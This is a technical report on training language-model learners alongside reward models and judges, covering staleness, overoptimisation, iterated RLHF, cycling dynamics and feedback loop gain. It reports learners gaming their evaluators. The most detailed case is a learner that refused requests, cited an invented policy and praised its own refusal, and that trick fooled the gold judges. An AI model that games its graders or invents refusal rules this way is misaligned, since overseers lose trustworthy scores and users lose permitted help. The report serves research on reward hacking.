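# Training an evaluator alongside the model it evaluates: stability and feedback loops

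## Two models in one training loop

Developers of large language models often train one model on the judgments of another. The first model writes answers, the second scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the first model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This report calls the first model the learner and the second the evaluator. Papers also call the learner the policy, the actor or the generator, and "evaluator" covers what they call reward models, judges, critics and verifiers.

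In the simplest version, the evaluator stays fixed while the learner trains. In co-training, both models train in the same run, either at once or in turns, and each changes what the other learns from. The evaluator can then adapt as the learner's answers change. But the learner also picks up the evaluator's errors, and its answers become the evaluator's training data, so those errors can feed back into the evaluator.

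### One round

Suppose the learner is asked for the sum of all the positive divisors of 28, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 14 + 28 = 56. It writes four answers. Answer A gives 56 with brief working. Answer B gives 28 after a long, tidy derivation that leaves 28 out of the list of divisors. Answer C gives 56 with no working. Answer D gives 55 because it misses the 1. The evaluator tends to give higher scores to neat working, and it scores the four answers 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, in that order.

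So the wrong answer B scores higher than the right answer C. The learner's update follows these scores, making answers like A and B more likely and answers like C and D less likely, so the learner picks up the evaluator's mistake.

The evaluator now trains on the same four answers, and the effect depends on where the labels come from. If the developers have an answer key, they can label C right and B wrong, and the update pushes the two scores towards their proper order. If they have no key and use the evaluator's own ranking as the label, the update widens B's lead over C. In the next round the learner may write two answers like B instead of one, and the mistake then makes up a larger share of the evaluator's data. The loop gain is the factor by which an error grows or shrinks over one full trip from evaluator to learner and back. Errors fade if the gain is below one and grow if it is above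 one.

Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Cooper*, ran a loop of this kind on mathematics problems with an answer key. At each step the learner samples a group of answers, a reward model scores them with the reference answer in its input, and the learner updates. The reward model then trains on a pair made up of one of the learner's answers that a rule-based checker accepts and a wrong answer that an assistant model makes by corrupting the accepted one. Because the learner supplies only the accepted answers, an error like the one in B would reach the reward model as a bad example only if the assistant model produced a similar one.

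### From scores to updates

In reinforcement learning, the learner samples an answer, the evaluator returns a number (the reward), and the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of the tokens, or word fragments, in that answer. The learner has no reference answer to copy, and nothing in the algorithm corrects a wrong reward.

The classic evaluator is a scalar reward model, a language model whose last layer developers have replaced so that it outputs a single number. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, the subject of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and the reward model learned from every pair in the ranking. The loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the difference between their scores:

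loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the model gives the preferred answer a 73% chance of winning, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the chance drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change the loss, so the comparison data don't determine the scores' overall level. InstructGPT's developers set this level by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

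A generative evaluator writes an assessment and then gives a verdict. V, Rathee and Anand (2025), in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling*, contrast this type with discriminative evaluators, which classify an answer directly and are lighter but narrower. Developers can get a numeric score from a generative evaluator in several ways. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, prompted for a short justification and a score out of five, and averaged three such attempts. Instead of a written score, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses the log-probability that the evaluator assigns to a set reply to a question such as "Is the answer correct?" as the reward. Because a generative evaluator produces text, reinforcement learning can train it in the same way as the learner, with a reward for each verdict that matches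 a known label.

Between the score and the learner's update sits one more calculation. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which InstructGPT used, needs an extra network to predict the expected score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

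A positive advantage makes an answer's tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. A clipping rule limits how much a single update can improve the training objective by changing those probabilities a lot. The four scores from the divisor question have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.32.

| Answer | Evaluator's score | Advantage | Advantage with correct 1/0 scores |
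|---|---|---|---|
| A: 56, brief working | 0.9 | +1.26 | +1 |
| B: 28, long tidy working | 0.7 | +0.63 | −1 |
| C: 56, no working | 0.3 | −0.63 | +1 |
| D: 55 | 0.1 | −1.26 | −1 |

Only score differences within the group affect the advantages. If all four scores are equal, every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) points out, and the learner learns nothing from the question. But scores of 0.52, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 produce exactly the advantages in the third column, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies the differences. An evaluator that barely separates the answers can therefore change the learner as much as one that separates them clearly, and much of that change may be noise.

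Many recipes also use a KL penalty to limit how far the learner moves from a reference model, usually the learner as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the learner's probabilities have moved from the reference model's. Training maximizes the reward minus β times this divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty. InstructGPT's developers added the penalty to stop the learner from over-optimizing the reward model, and *DeepSeekMath* set β to 0.04. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the evaluator is right, so it slows good changes as well as bad ones. The multi-round version of GRPO also resets the reference model to the current learner at each round, so the penalty limits how far the learner moves in each round but not in total. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), many implementations remove the penalty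 by setting β to zero.

### Ancestry

Researchers were training models alongside their evaluators before language models existed. Actor-critic methods, a long-standing family of reinforcement learning algorithms, train one network to act and another to predict how well the actions will turn out. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, alternated between training an image generator and training a discriminator to tell its images from real ones. They proved that the pair converges, given enough capacity, if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, though they said this takes too much computation in practice. They also warned that a generator loses variety if it trains too long against an old discriminator. Pfau and Vinyals (2016), in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods*, described adversarial networks as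 a special kind of actor-critic method, prone to the same oscillation and collapse. They observed that only the scoring network has direct access to outside information, which is real rewards in actor-critic methods and real images in adversarial networks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback kept that feature. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, fitted a reward predictor to people's comparisons of one- to two-second clips while a game-playing or robot-control policy trained against its predictions. Freezing the reward model became standard practice only later, with language models. AI feedback also later replaced some of the human feedback. For *Constitutional AI* (2022), a language model guided by written principles labelled 182,831 comparisons for harmlessness, and humans supplied 135,296 for helpfulness.

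### Five arrangements, and who labels the data

Present-day loops differ first in what happens to the evaluator's weights.

| Arrangement | The evaluator during the learner's training |
|---|---|
| Frozen evaluator | Its weights never change |
| Evaluator retrained between rounds | Its weights hold still within a round; developers retrain it before the next |
| Separate evaluator trained in turns | Its own weights change every few steps, in alternation with the learner's |
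| Live evaluator | The learner's current weights do the scoring, so each update to the learner changes the evaluator as a side effect |
| One set of weights trained in both roles | The same weights answer and score, and training rewards both jobs |

These loops differ just as much in where the evaluator's labels come from. An anchor is information from outside the loop, such as a known answer or a human label. Two loops in the same row of the table can have very different anchors.

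With a frozen evaluator, all the labels are collected before the learner starts training. InstructGPT's contractors had mostly ranked outputs of earlier models, so their labels provided little information about answers the learner would write late in training. Retraining the evaluator between rounds addresses this problem. In its iterative version, *DeepSeekMath* trains the reward model on the current learner's answers, labelled by rules that check the final answer, and mixes in 10% of older data.

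*RL Tango* (2025) trains two separate models in turns. Its evaluator judges each step of a solution, then gives an overall verdict, and earns a reward when the verdict agrees with the known answer. The learner is rewarded based on both the known answer and the step judgments, which no label checks directly. If the step judgments improve, it is because better step-by-step reasoning leads to better verdicts. Even rule-based labels can be wrong. Hong and colleagues tested the checker behind *Cooper* on a benchmark of answers with known status. It accepted 360 answers, of which 345 were correct, and rejected or missed another 204 correct ones.

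Yuan and colleagues used human data to guide their live evaluator only at the start. They first trained the model on 3,200 human-written examples and 1,630 examples of judging whose scores agreed with human rankings. The model then wrote and scored four answers to each new prompt, and the researchers used the best and worst as a training pair for the next version. The model's ability to judge improved even though no later training targeted it, but the researchers expected the effect to level off.

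When one set of weights trains as both learner and evaluator, the evaluator's reward may be firmly anchored or not anchored at all. In *OASES* (2026), a method for models that search for information, the evaluator answers the original question using what the search has found so far, and its reward depends on how that answer compares with the known one. The system in *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) writes long research reports, which have no answer key. Its evaluator is rewarded for choosing grading criteria under which the learner's reports are consistent with one another. Consistency is a much weaker anchor, if it is one at all, because the reports can all repeat the same error. Large systems also use this type of loop, including *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), in which the learner is trained both for its tasks and as its own generative evaluator. Shan and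 Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, warn that updating grading criteria together with the learner risks feedback loops, shifting criteria and dependence on the evaluator.

### Four faults

Those warnings cover several distinct problems, which call for different repairs.

Staleness is the loss of accuracy in an unchanged evaluator when the learner's outputs change. For example, an evaluator trained on half-page proofs might judge nine in ten of them correctly. If the learner were writing four-page proofs five hundred steps later, the same evaluator might judge only seven in ten correctly. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) reports a similar decline in three fixed evaluators. Measured against the proof checker Lean, all three lost accuracy as the learner trained, but at very different rates.

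Reward hacking is a rise in the evaluator's score without a rise in the quality that the score is meant to measure. Suppose the closing line "I have verified this by substitution" adds 0.2 to any score. Soon every answer ends with it, and the average score climbs while the share of correct answers stays at 40%. Detecting this requires an outside measure, a test of quality that neither model trains on or can influence. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), one learner's rating on a separate "Gold" scale peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The fall shows that more training against the evaluator had stopped helping, but not whether hacking or staleness caused it.

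Drift is a change over training in the score that an evaluator gives to the same answer. A developer can measure it by having the evaluator grade the same essay every week. The score might rise from 6 out of 10 in the first week to 8 in the third. If the essay deserved an 8 all along, this drift is an improvement. If every answer to a question gains the same two points, GRPO cancels the gain when it subtracts the group's mean score. Drift does harm when it favours some answers over others for the wrong reasons.

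Collapse is when an evaluator gives nearly the same verdict on everything, or a learner gives nearly the same answer to every prompt. For example, if nine in ten early translations are bad, an evaluator that always returns "incorrect" is 90% accurate, but the learner's advantages all go to zero. The evaluator in *RL Tango* collapsed this way early in training, before the researchers gave extra weight to the rarer correct solutions. A collapsed learner might return the same poem for every poetry request.

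A frozen evaluator cannot drift, because its weights never change, but it can go stale, and a learner can hack it. Retraining it on recent answers is the obvious fix for staleness, but it also makes drift possible.

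## Why a fixed evaluator goes stale, and what retraining it repairs

Training reinforces an overrated answer as strongly as one that deserves the same score. So the longer a model trains against a fixed evaluator, the more of its top-scoring answers are ones the evaluator overrates.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out a simple case in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores four points above average is then, on average, only two points better, and the other two points are error. Quality still rises with the score, so a learner trained against this evaluator would keep improving, but by less than its scores suggest. Real learners eventually get worse, so random error can't be the whole explanation.

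Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike those in the evaluator's training data. Suppose the training answers ran from one line to one page, and the longer ones were usually better. The evaluator may learn that longer is better, with no data on ten-page answers to correct it, and a learner rewarded for length will eventually write ten-page answers. In other experiments in the InstructGPT setting, Gao and colleagues had seen learners write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

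In a 2017 experiment, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward predictor only on comparisons from the beginning of the agent's training. On the video game Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless volleys that repeated the same moves. The predictor had captured part of the game's real reward, and the agent maximized that part. When the comparisons continued throughout training, the Pong agent performed nearly as well as one trained on the real score.

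### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring this effect with human labels would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. Its "gold" labels trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A learner then trained against one of the small models while the gold model tracked its real progress. The small model's score kept climbing, but the gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

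gold score = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the learner and its starting point. The constant α reflects how much the learner gains per unit of distance, and β how quickly the evaluator's errors eat into that gain. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score is back at its starting level once d is e times larger, or about 2.7 times. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the learner is at its best at a KL of about 20 and has lost everything it gained by about 148.

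Larger reward models had a smaller β, which makes the peak higher and later. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Learners of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. A KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the learner closer to its starting point but didn't improve the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues warned that this result may depend on their training settings.

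The same curve also fits methods that train the learner directly on preference pairs, without a separate evaluator. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it had half the error of a quadratic curve.

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating training as a selection problem. The learner picks from a large pool of answers whose quality is normally distributed, guided by M comparisons and allowed a KL divergence of at most K. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

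√min(log M, K)

so whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. Once K passes roughly log M, moving further from the starting point brings no more real quality and risks overoptimisation. Because of the logarithm and the square root, extra data raises the limit slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40%. In tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Those tests selected or reweighted a fixed model's answers, which is a milder form of optimisation than reinforcement learning.

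### Does a stronger frozen evaluator help?

If larger reward models peak later, starting with a good enough evaluator might make retraining unnecessary. Wang (2026) tested this in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* using school mathematics problems from GSM8K. Wang used GRPO to train learners with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters against frozen evaluators that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. The table shows the smaller learner's results with three evaluators from the Qwen2.5 family.

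| Evaluator's parameters | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 | Steps until substantially fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 14 |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 17 |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 49 |

An evaluator is "substantially fooled" once the share of wrong answers it accepts has risen 30% of the way from its starting value to 100%. Within the family, larger evaluators took longer to reach this point, and their final rise was smaller. Size is a poor predictor across families, though. Among evaluators with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the final rise ranged from 37% to 85% of the way.

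None of the 12 pairings raised average accuracy on unseen problems by more than four percentage points at any time. To check whether the evaluators were the cause, Wang repeated the training with rewards based on the correct answers. The larger learner then gained 5.4 points, so the evaluators had limited its improvement. The smaller learner made no detectable gain even with correct rewards, so the 7-billion evaluator may not have caused its flat accuracy. The weaker evaluators probably did cause the falls in accuracy seen under them, since correct rewards produced no such fall.

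The wrong answers that scored well were often ordinary. In one, the learner had to add 5, 8 and 28 pictures. It set out every step correctly but wrote 31 instead of 41, and the 7-billion-parameter evaluator gave it 0.82 out of 1. Wang describes the learners as exploiting mistakes that the evaluators were making before training began. An evaluator can therefore lose accuracy even if the learner never writes anything unfamiliar, because the kinds of answer the evaluator misjudges become more common.

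Evaluators that reason before scoring might catch such slips. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested them on open-ended requests, which have no answer key. The gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, a large model that scored answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used its scores to train two kinds of smaller Qwen3 evaluators. One kind predicted the score directly, while the other was also trained on the gold model's reasoning and wrote out its reasoning before scoring. The researchers then trained three learners with 4 to 8 billion parameters against the frozen evaluators for up to 1,200 steps.

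Every learner trained against a direct evaluator ended up hacking it, with a training score near the maximum and a falling gold score. Larger direct evaluators delayed the fall and allowed a higher peak, but neither the 14-billion-parameter one nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. With the reasoning evaluators, gold scores kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after 700 to 1,000 steps.

When the researchers read the outputs, they found that this apparent success came from a trick that worked on the gold model as well. The Llama learner, with 8 billion parameters, refused the request, cited an invented policy against it, and added a note approving its own refusal. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge, where the learner scored 89.6% in creative writing, just behind OpenAI's o3 at 92.4%. Changing the gold model's instructions to target the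 trick didn't stop it.

So a stronger frozen evaluator can delay hacking but also make it harder to see. Developers can detect hacking when the gold score falls, but here it rose. The gold model was a poor outside measure because the evaluators had learned from its reasoning and could share its blind spots. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning evaluators without that reasoning, the learners hacked them in the usual way and the gold score revealed it. But shared blind spots can't explain everything, because GPT-4.1 was also fooled, and it had no part in training the evaluators.

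Accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict these results. A 14-billion-parameter direct evaluator, given grading criteria by the gold model, reached 89.7 agreement with the gold scores, where 100 is perfect, and an 8-billion-parameter reasoning evaluator reached 89.3. Learners trained against the direct evaluator hacked it in the usual way, while those trained against the reasoning evaluator earned high gold scores.

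### What four rounds of retraining repaired

The alternative, iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (iterated RLHF), retrains the evaluator between rounds on comparisons of the current learner's answers.

Gao and colleagues used their curve to predict what this would achieve. Divide a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model. Each round then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and together they give

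gold score = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. A second round adds 0.69βd, a third 0.41βd and a fourth 0.29βd, so the returns shrink quickly. Retraining does not change α, so it does not reduce purely random errors in the scores. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add together.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the rounds without relying on those assumptions. Their learner had 410 million parameters, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a 7-billion-parameter model stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model from the same starting checkpoint, and trained the learner for 6,000 PPO steps. They used eight random seeds for every setting except the simplest,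 which had four. That setting used only the latest data and reward model and restarted the learner each round.

In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 and turned negative. The learner restarted from its original weights each round. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high KL, however the researchers combined the comparison data. Most methods gained little after the third round. This fits the logarithm in the earlier prediction only loosely, because restarting the learner each round doesn't divide one long optimization run into shorter ones.

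The choice of which comparisons to carry over between rounds mattered most. Wolf and colleagues trained each new reward model on the latest comparisons only, on an equal sample from every round, or on all the comparisons so far. Using all of them gave the best gold scores, most clearly at KL values between 50 and 200, partly because the pooled set was four times as large by the last round. The equal sample, which kept the amount of data fixed, did only slightly better than the latest comparisons alone. Old comparisons therefore seem to help mainly by adding to the total amount of data, and training on all of them takes more compute every round.

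The researchers also tried carrying over the old reward models themselves, by averaging their scores, taking the lowest score, or averaging their weights. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or weights did about as well as using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging the scores and taking the lowest one both improved a lot, and by the fourth round they performed almost as well as pooling the data.

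Whether the learner recovered depended on the weights it started from. Restarting from the original learner was the most robust choice. A learner that continued from its previous weights overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. Its answers had also become less varied, which leaves reinforcement learning with fewer alternatives to choose from. Starting each round partway between the old and new weights gave steady improvement but didn't recover the runs that had gone badly wrong. Retraining can repair the evaluator and still leave the learner damaged. Restarting discards whatever the learner had learned in earlier rounds, except for what the reward model retains.

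Some overoptimisation remained in every setting. Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of the reward model's scores with the gold model's, because averages can hide disagreements about the highest-scoring answers. The two distributions diverged again at high KL in all four rounds. More rounds would not necessarily close the gap, since a small change in the reward model can lead PPO to produce a very different learner.

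The study used small models, and a gold model supplied consistent new labels in every round, so it is evidence for retraining with a consistent source of labels. Even with accurate labels, retraining can backfire. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) showed that the learner's choice of answers influences the reward model's future weights, and that feedback on bad answers with high scores can reinforce the error that produced those scores. In the paper's experiments with small networks, this was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent true quality.

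### Showing the evaluator the learner's internal state

Full retraining in every round is slow and needs new labels. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) proposes a less demanding way to keep the reward model current. Besides the answer's text, its reward model receives the learner's hidden states, which are the internal activations the learner computes as it processes the answer. A small attention module combines these with the reward model's own representation of the text, and a scoring head turns the result into a number. After each update of the learner, the module and the head are retrained while the rest of the reward model stays frozen.

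For each prompt, the answer the reward model scores highest is treated as the better one and the answer it scores lowest as the worse one. With no new labels, the reward model trains on its own ranking, as in the divisor example without an answer key. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a related method that also trains the reward model on the learner's recent answers, but drops ambiguous ones first.

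The reported gains are large for such a small change. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark for chat models, an 8-billion-parameter Llama learner trained against a frozen reward model won 28.4% of comparisons after a correction for answer length. Updating only the scoring head, without hidden states, raised the win rate to 31.0%, and the full method raised it to 34.5%. Replacing the hidden states with random noise lowered it to 25.4%, so the states carry useful information. The reward model's accuracy on a separate set of preference pairs also rose, from 72.3% to 78.6%.

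In principle, the method gives the learner a new way to influence its score. An ordinary evaluator takes only text as input, so an answer gets the same score whichever model wrote it. Here the score also depends on the learner's weights. Huang and colleagues found that the hidden states for the same answer differed significantly between training steps, so its score could drift even if the reward model's own weights did not change.

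In practice, the learner's ability to raise its own scores through its hidden states is fairly limited. Reinforcement learning treats the reward as a plain number, so no gradient runs from the score back through the hidden states to the learner. All the answers in a group also come from the same weights, and a change that raised every score equally would cancel out. The reward model's original representation makes up at least 60% or 70% of the mix, depending on the learner. The learner could still inflate its scores indirectly, because some texts may produce hidden states that the scoring head overrates. Training would make those texts more common, and the head would then train on pairs labelled using its own inflated scores.

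Huang and colleagues' results show no clear sign of this. The Llama learner's answers were about 8% shorter than with the frozen reward model, which rules out padding as the source of the gain. But AlpacaEval 2 uses a language model as judge, and the learner in Liu and colleagues' study fooled two such judges. A more direct test would score one fixed set of answers with hidden states from early and late versions of the learner, then check any changes in the scores against human ratings.

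## When two models that learn from each other settle, cycle or diverge

In Huang and colleagues' method, the reward model treats the answer it scores highest as the better one. Whatever the learner does to earn a high score therefore becomes the reward model's next example of a good answer, so training pushes both models in the same direction. Other loops train the two models against each other, by rewarding the evaluator for telling the learner's answers apart from an expert's and rewarding the learner for answers that pass as the expert's.

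When two models have opposed aims, each one's progress undoes the other's, and the pair may cycle. When their aims are aligned, an error they share may grow because nothing inside the loop counteracts it. An evaluator trained against an answer key fits neither case, because its reward depends on the key and not on how well the learner does. Two examples small enough to work by hand show what causes cycling and growing errors, and what stops them.

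### Opposed aims: a game with one number each

Suppose the learner's answers differ from an expert's only in length. Let x be the number of pages by which they are too long, with negative values for answers that are too short. The evaluator also has a single number, y, which is its penalty for each extra page. The total penalty on the learner's answers, compared with the expert's, is then

loss = xy

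The learner adjusts x to lower this loss, and the evaluator adjusts y to raise it, since a larger difference in penalty better separates the two sources. The game has one resting point, x = 0 and y = 0, where the answers match the expert's and length does not affect the evaluator's score.

With step size h, gradient training changes the two numbers as follows:

new x = x − hy

new y = y + hx

If answers start one page too long with no penalty, and h is 0.1, the penalty grows for as long as the answers are too long. After about 16 steps the answers are the right length, but the penalty is at its highest, so the learner keeps shortening them. After another 16 steps they are about a page too short, and the evaluator starts to penalise short answers instead. A full cycle takes about 63 steps.

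Each cycle is also wider than the last. The squares of the updated x and y add up to (1 + h²)(x² + y²), so with h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from the resting point by the square root of 1.01. After 100 steps, the distance is 1.64 times its starting value. A smaller step size slows the growth but doesn't stop it. With steps a tenth as large, it takes 1,000 steps to go about as far around the cycle, and the distance grows to 1.05 times its starting value.

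If the models take turns, so that the evaluator responds to the learner's new x, the quantity x² + y² − hxy never changes. The pair then circles indefinitely at nearly the same distance. To make it settle, the evaluator needs some damping, which here means a cost for holding a strong preference. With a damping coefficient of 1, the evaluator's update becomes

new y = y + h(x − y)

and the distance shrinks by about 5% per step.

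| How the models update | Distance after 100 steps, starting from 1 |
|---|---|
| Both at once | 1.64 |
| In turns | Between 0.98 and 1.03 |
| Both at once, with the evaluator damped | About 0.01 |

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, analysed a family of games that includes this one. Each game is about the simplest possible generative adversarial network (GAN), a type of model introduced by Goodfellow and colleagues. All the real data sit at one point, the generator produces a single point, and the discriminator is a straight line. They proved that simultaneous updates move away from the resting point at any step size, and found that alternating updates circle it. They attributed this to the fact that nothing pushes the discriminator back to neutral, even when the generator already reproduces the data exactly. A penalty on the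 discriminator's slope supplies that push, and both kinds of update then converge if the learning rates are small enough and the pair starts near the resting point.

They proved a similar result for full networks, under stricter conditions. The generator must be able to reproduce the data exactly, the discriminator must detect any departure from the data, and training must start close enough to the resting point. In their image experiments, the generator trained without the penalty soon produced only a few kinds of picture, while training with the penalty was stable on all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

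Language models fit these conditions poorly. A small learner may not be able to write exactly as an expert does, and the theorem doesn't specify how close to equilibrium training must start. The penalty also depends on how the discriminator responds to tiny changes in an image, but an answer made of discrete tokens can't change by a tiny amount. The need for damping applies to language models more readily than this particular penalty does.

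### A faster evaluator

Another approach is to slow the learner down. If it changes slowly enough, the evaluator has always nearly caught up, and the learner trains against an evaluator that is close to its best. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, turned this idea into a training rule with separate learning rates for the two networks. Using an earlier theorem on such processes, they showed that the pair converges to a local equilibrium, where neither network can improve by a small change of its own. The proof needs five assumptions:

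- Both networks' gradients change smoothly with the weights, which rules out some common network designs.
- Both learning rates decay towards zero, slowly enough that training can still cover any distance, and the learner's becomes negligible next to the evaluator's.
- Random errors in the gradients average out to zero and have limited variance.
- For any fixed learner nearby, the evaluator settles at a best response that shifts smoothly as the learner changes, and the learner settles when it trains against those best responses.
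- The weights stay bounded.

The game xy violates the fourth assumption. While the answers are even slightly too long, the evaluator can always do better by raising its penalty, so it has no best response to settle at. Mescheder and colleagues tried two time-scale updates on their version of the game and found that these did not help. Damping gives the evaluator a best response. With a coefficient of 1, its best response to x is y = x, and a slow learner facing that response takes the update x − hx, which goes straight to zero. Heusel and colleagues suggest weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, as a way to meet the assumption.

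When the two networks learn at equal speeds, the theory guarantees only that training keeps returning to some neighbourhood of the solution, which can be very large. In the paper's experiments on four image datasets and one text dataset, separate learning rates gave better results than conventional training.

What matters is how much one model's update disturbs the other's task, and the learning rate is only a rough guide to this. Heusel and colleagues point out that a generator with the higher learning rate may still disturb the discriminator very little. But in a language model, a small update may spread a new opening phrase to most answers. Developers who train a language model and its evaluator together approximate the separation of speeds with update schedules and slowly changing copies of the evaluator.

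### Aligned aims and the loop gain

One number, the evaluator's bias, is enough to describe the aligned case. In a made-up example, the evaluator favours answers 10 words longer than people want. The learner overshoots this preference by a factor k of 1.2 and writes answers 12 words too long. It overshoots because every extra word still earns a little more reward, and it stops only when something else, such as a KL penalty, holds it back.

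The evaluator then retrains on the learner's answers as examples of good writing. A fraction a of its new data consists of trusted labels with no length bias. Its next bias is therefore

next bias = k(1 − a) × current bias

and the loop gain is k(1 − a).

| Share of trusted labels | Loop gain | Bias after ten rounds, starting from 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 62 words |
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 22 words |
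| 0.25 | 0.9 | 3.5 words |

One label in ten slows the growth a lot but doesn't stop it. The bias shrinks only when a is larger than 1 − 1/k, which is one in six here and one in two if the learner doubles every bias. A stronger KL penalty lowers k and so reduces the number of labels needed. If k falls below 1, the bias fades without any labels.

A gain below one doesn't guarantee a small error. If each round also adds one word of fresh bias, a loop with a gain of 0.9 settles at 10 words, because 0.9 × 10 + 1 = 10. With a gain of 0.5, it would settle at 2. The fresh bias can come from the trusted labels meant to correct the evaluator. If annotators like answers 4 words too long and supply a quarter of the data, they add one word of bias per round. With a gain of 0.9, the evaluator's bias again settles at 10 words, two and a half times the annotators' own.

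### The theorem behind the example

Real evaluators have billions of parameters, but a similar condition applies to them in principle. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they later learn from. Its example is a bank that charges high interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on those defaults, the model learns partly from the effects of its own predictions. The same happens to an evaluator if its scores shape the answers it later trains on.

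Their theorem uses three quantities, written here for an evaluator:

- ε is the sensitivity: how far the distribution of answers moves when the evaluator's weights move by one unit.
- β is the smoothness of the evaluator's loss: the most its gradient can change when the answers or the weights change by one unit.
- γ is the strong convexity of that loss: how sharply it curves upwards around its minimum, and so how firmly the data fix a single best evaluator.

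When two evaluators each shape their own data and are retrained on it, the distance between their weights is multiplied by at most εβ/γ, so this factor is an upper limit on the loop gain. If it is below one, repeated retraining converges from any starting point to a single stable evaluator, which further retraining leaves unchanged.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extended the theorem to data that come partly from outside the loop. If a share α of the data comes from outside, the factor is multiplied by 1 − α, just as trusted labels multiply k by 1 − a. In a credit-scoring simulation, they also measured how much more loss the model accumulated than the stable model. A larger outside share reduced this excess loss when the outside population stayed the same, but increased it when the population changed at random every round. For an evaluator, this would be a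 reason to keep annotators' instructions the same from one batch to the next.

Perdomo and colleagues showed by counterexample that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. In one counterexample, the loss is linear and the retrained model alternates between 1 and −1 forever. Aligned loops tend to amplify errors, but a retraining loop can also cycle if each round's data push the model back past where it started.

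A loop can also converge to a bad result. A stable model has the lowest loss on the data it produces, but a different model might produce data that allows a lower loss. Perdomo and colleagues showed that the stable model and the best model are close together if the sensitivity is low and the loss is strongly convex and doesn't change too steeply with the data. Without such limits, retraining can converge to the worst model. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes problems in which the unique stable model has the highest loss of any model when each is measured on the data it produces.

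### Where language models break the conditions

Strong convexity is the assumption that most clearly fails. A neural network's loss has many minima, and many settings of the weights compute the same function, so the data don't determine a single best evaluator. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of this problem by describing the model through its predictions instead of its weights. But the evaluated model's answers must still change only gradually when the evaluator changes, and Wolf and colleagues warned that PPO doesn't guarantee this.

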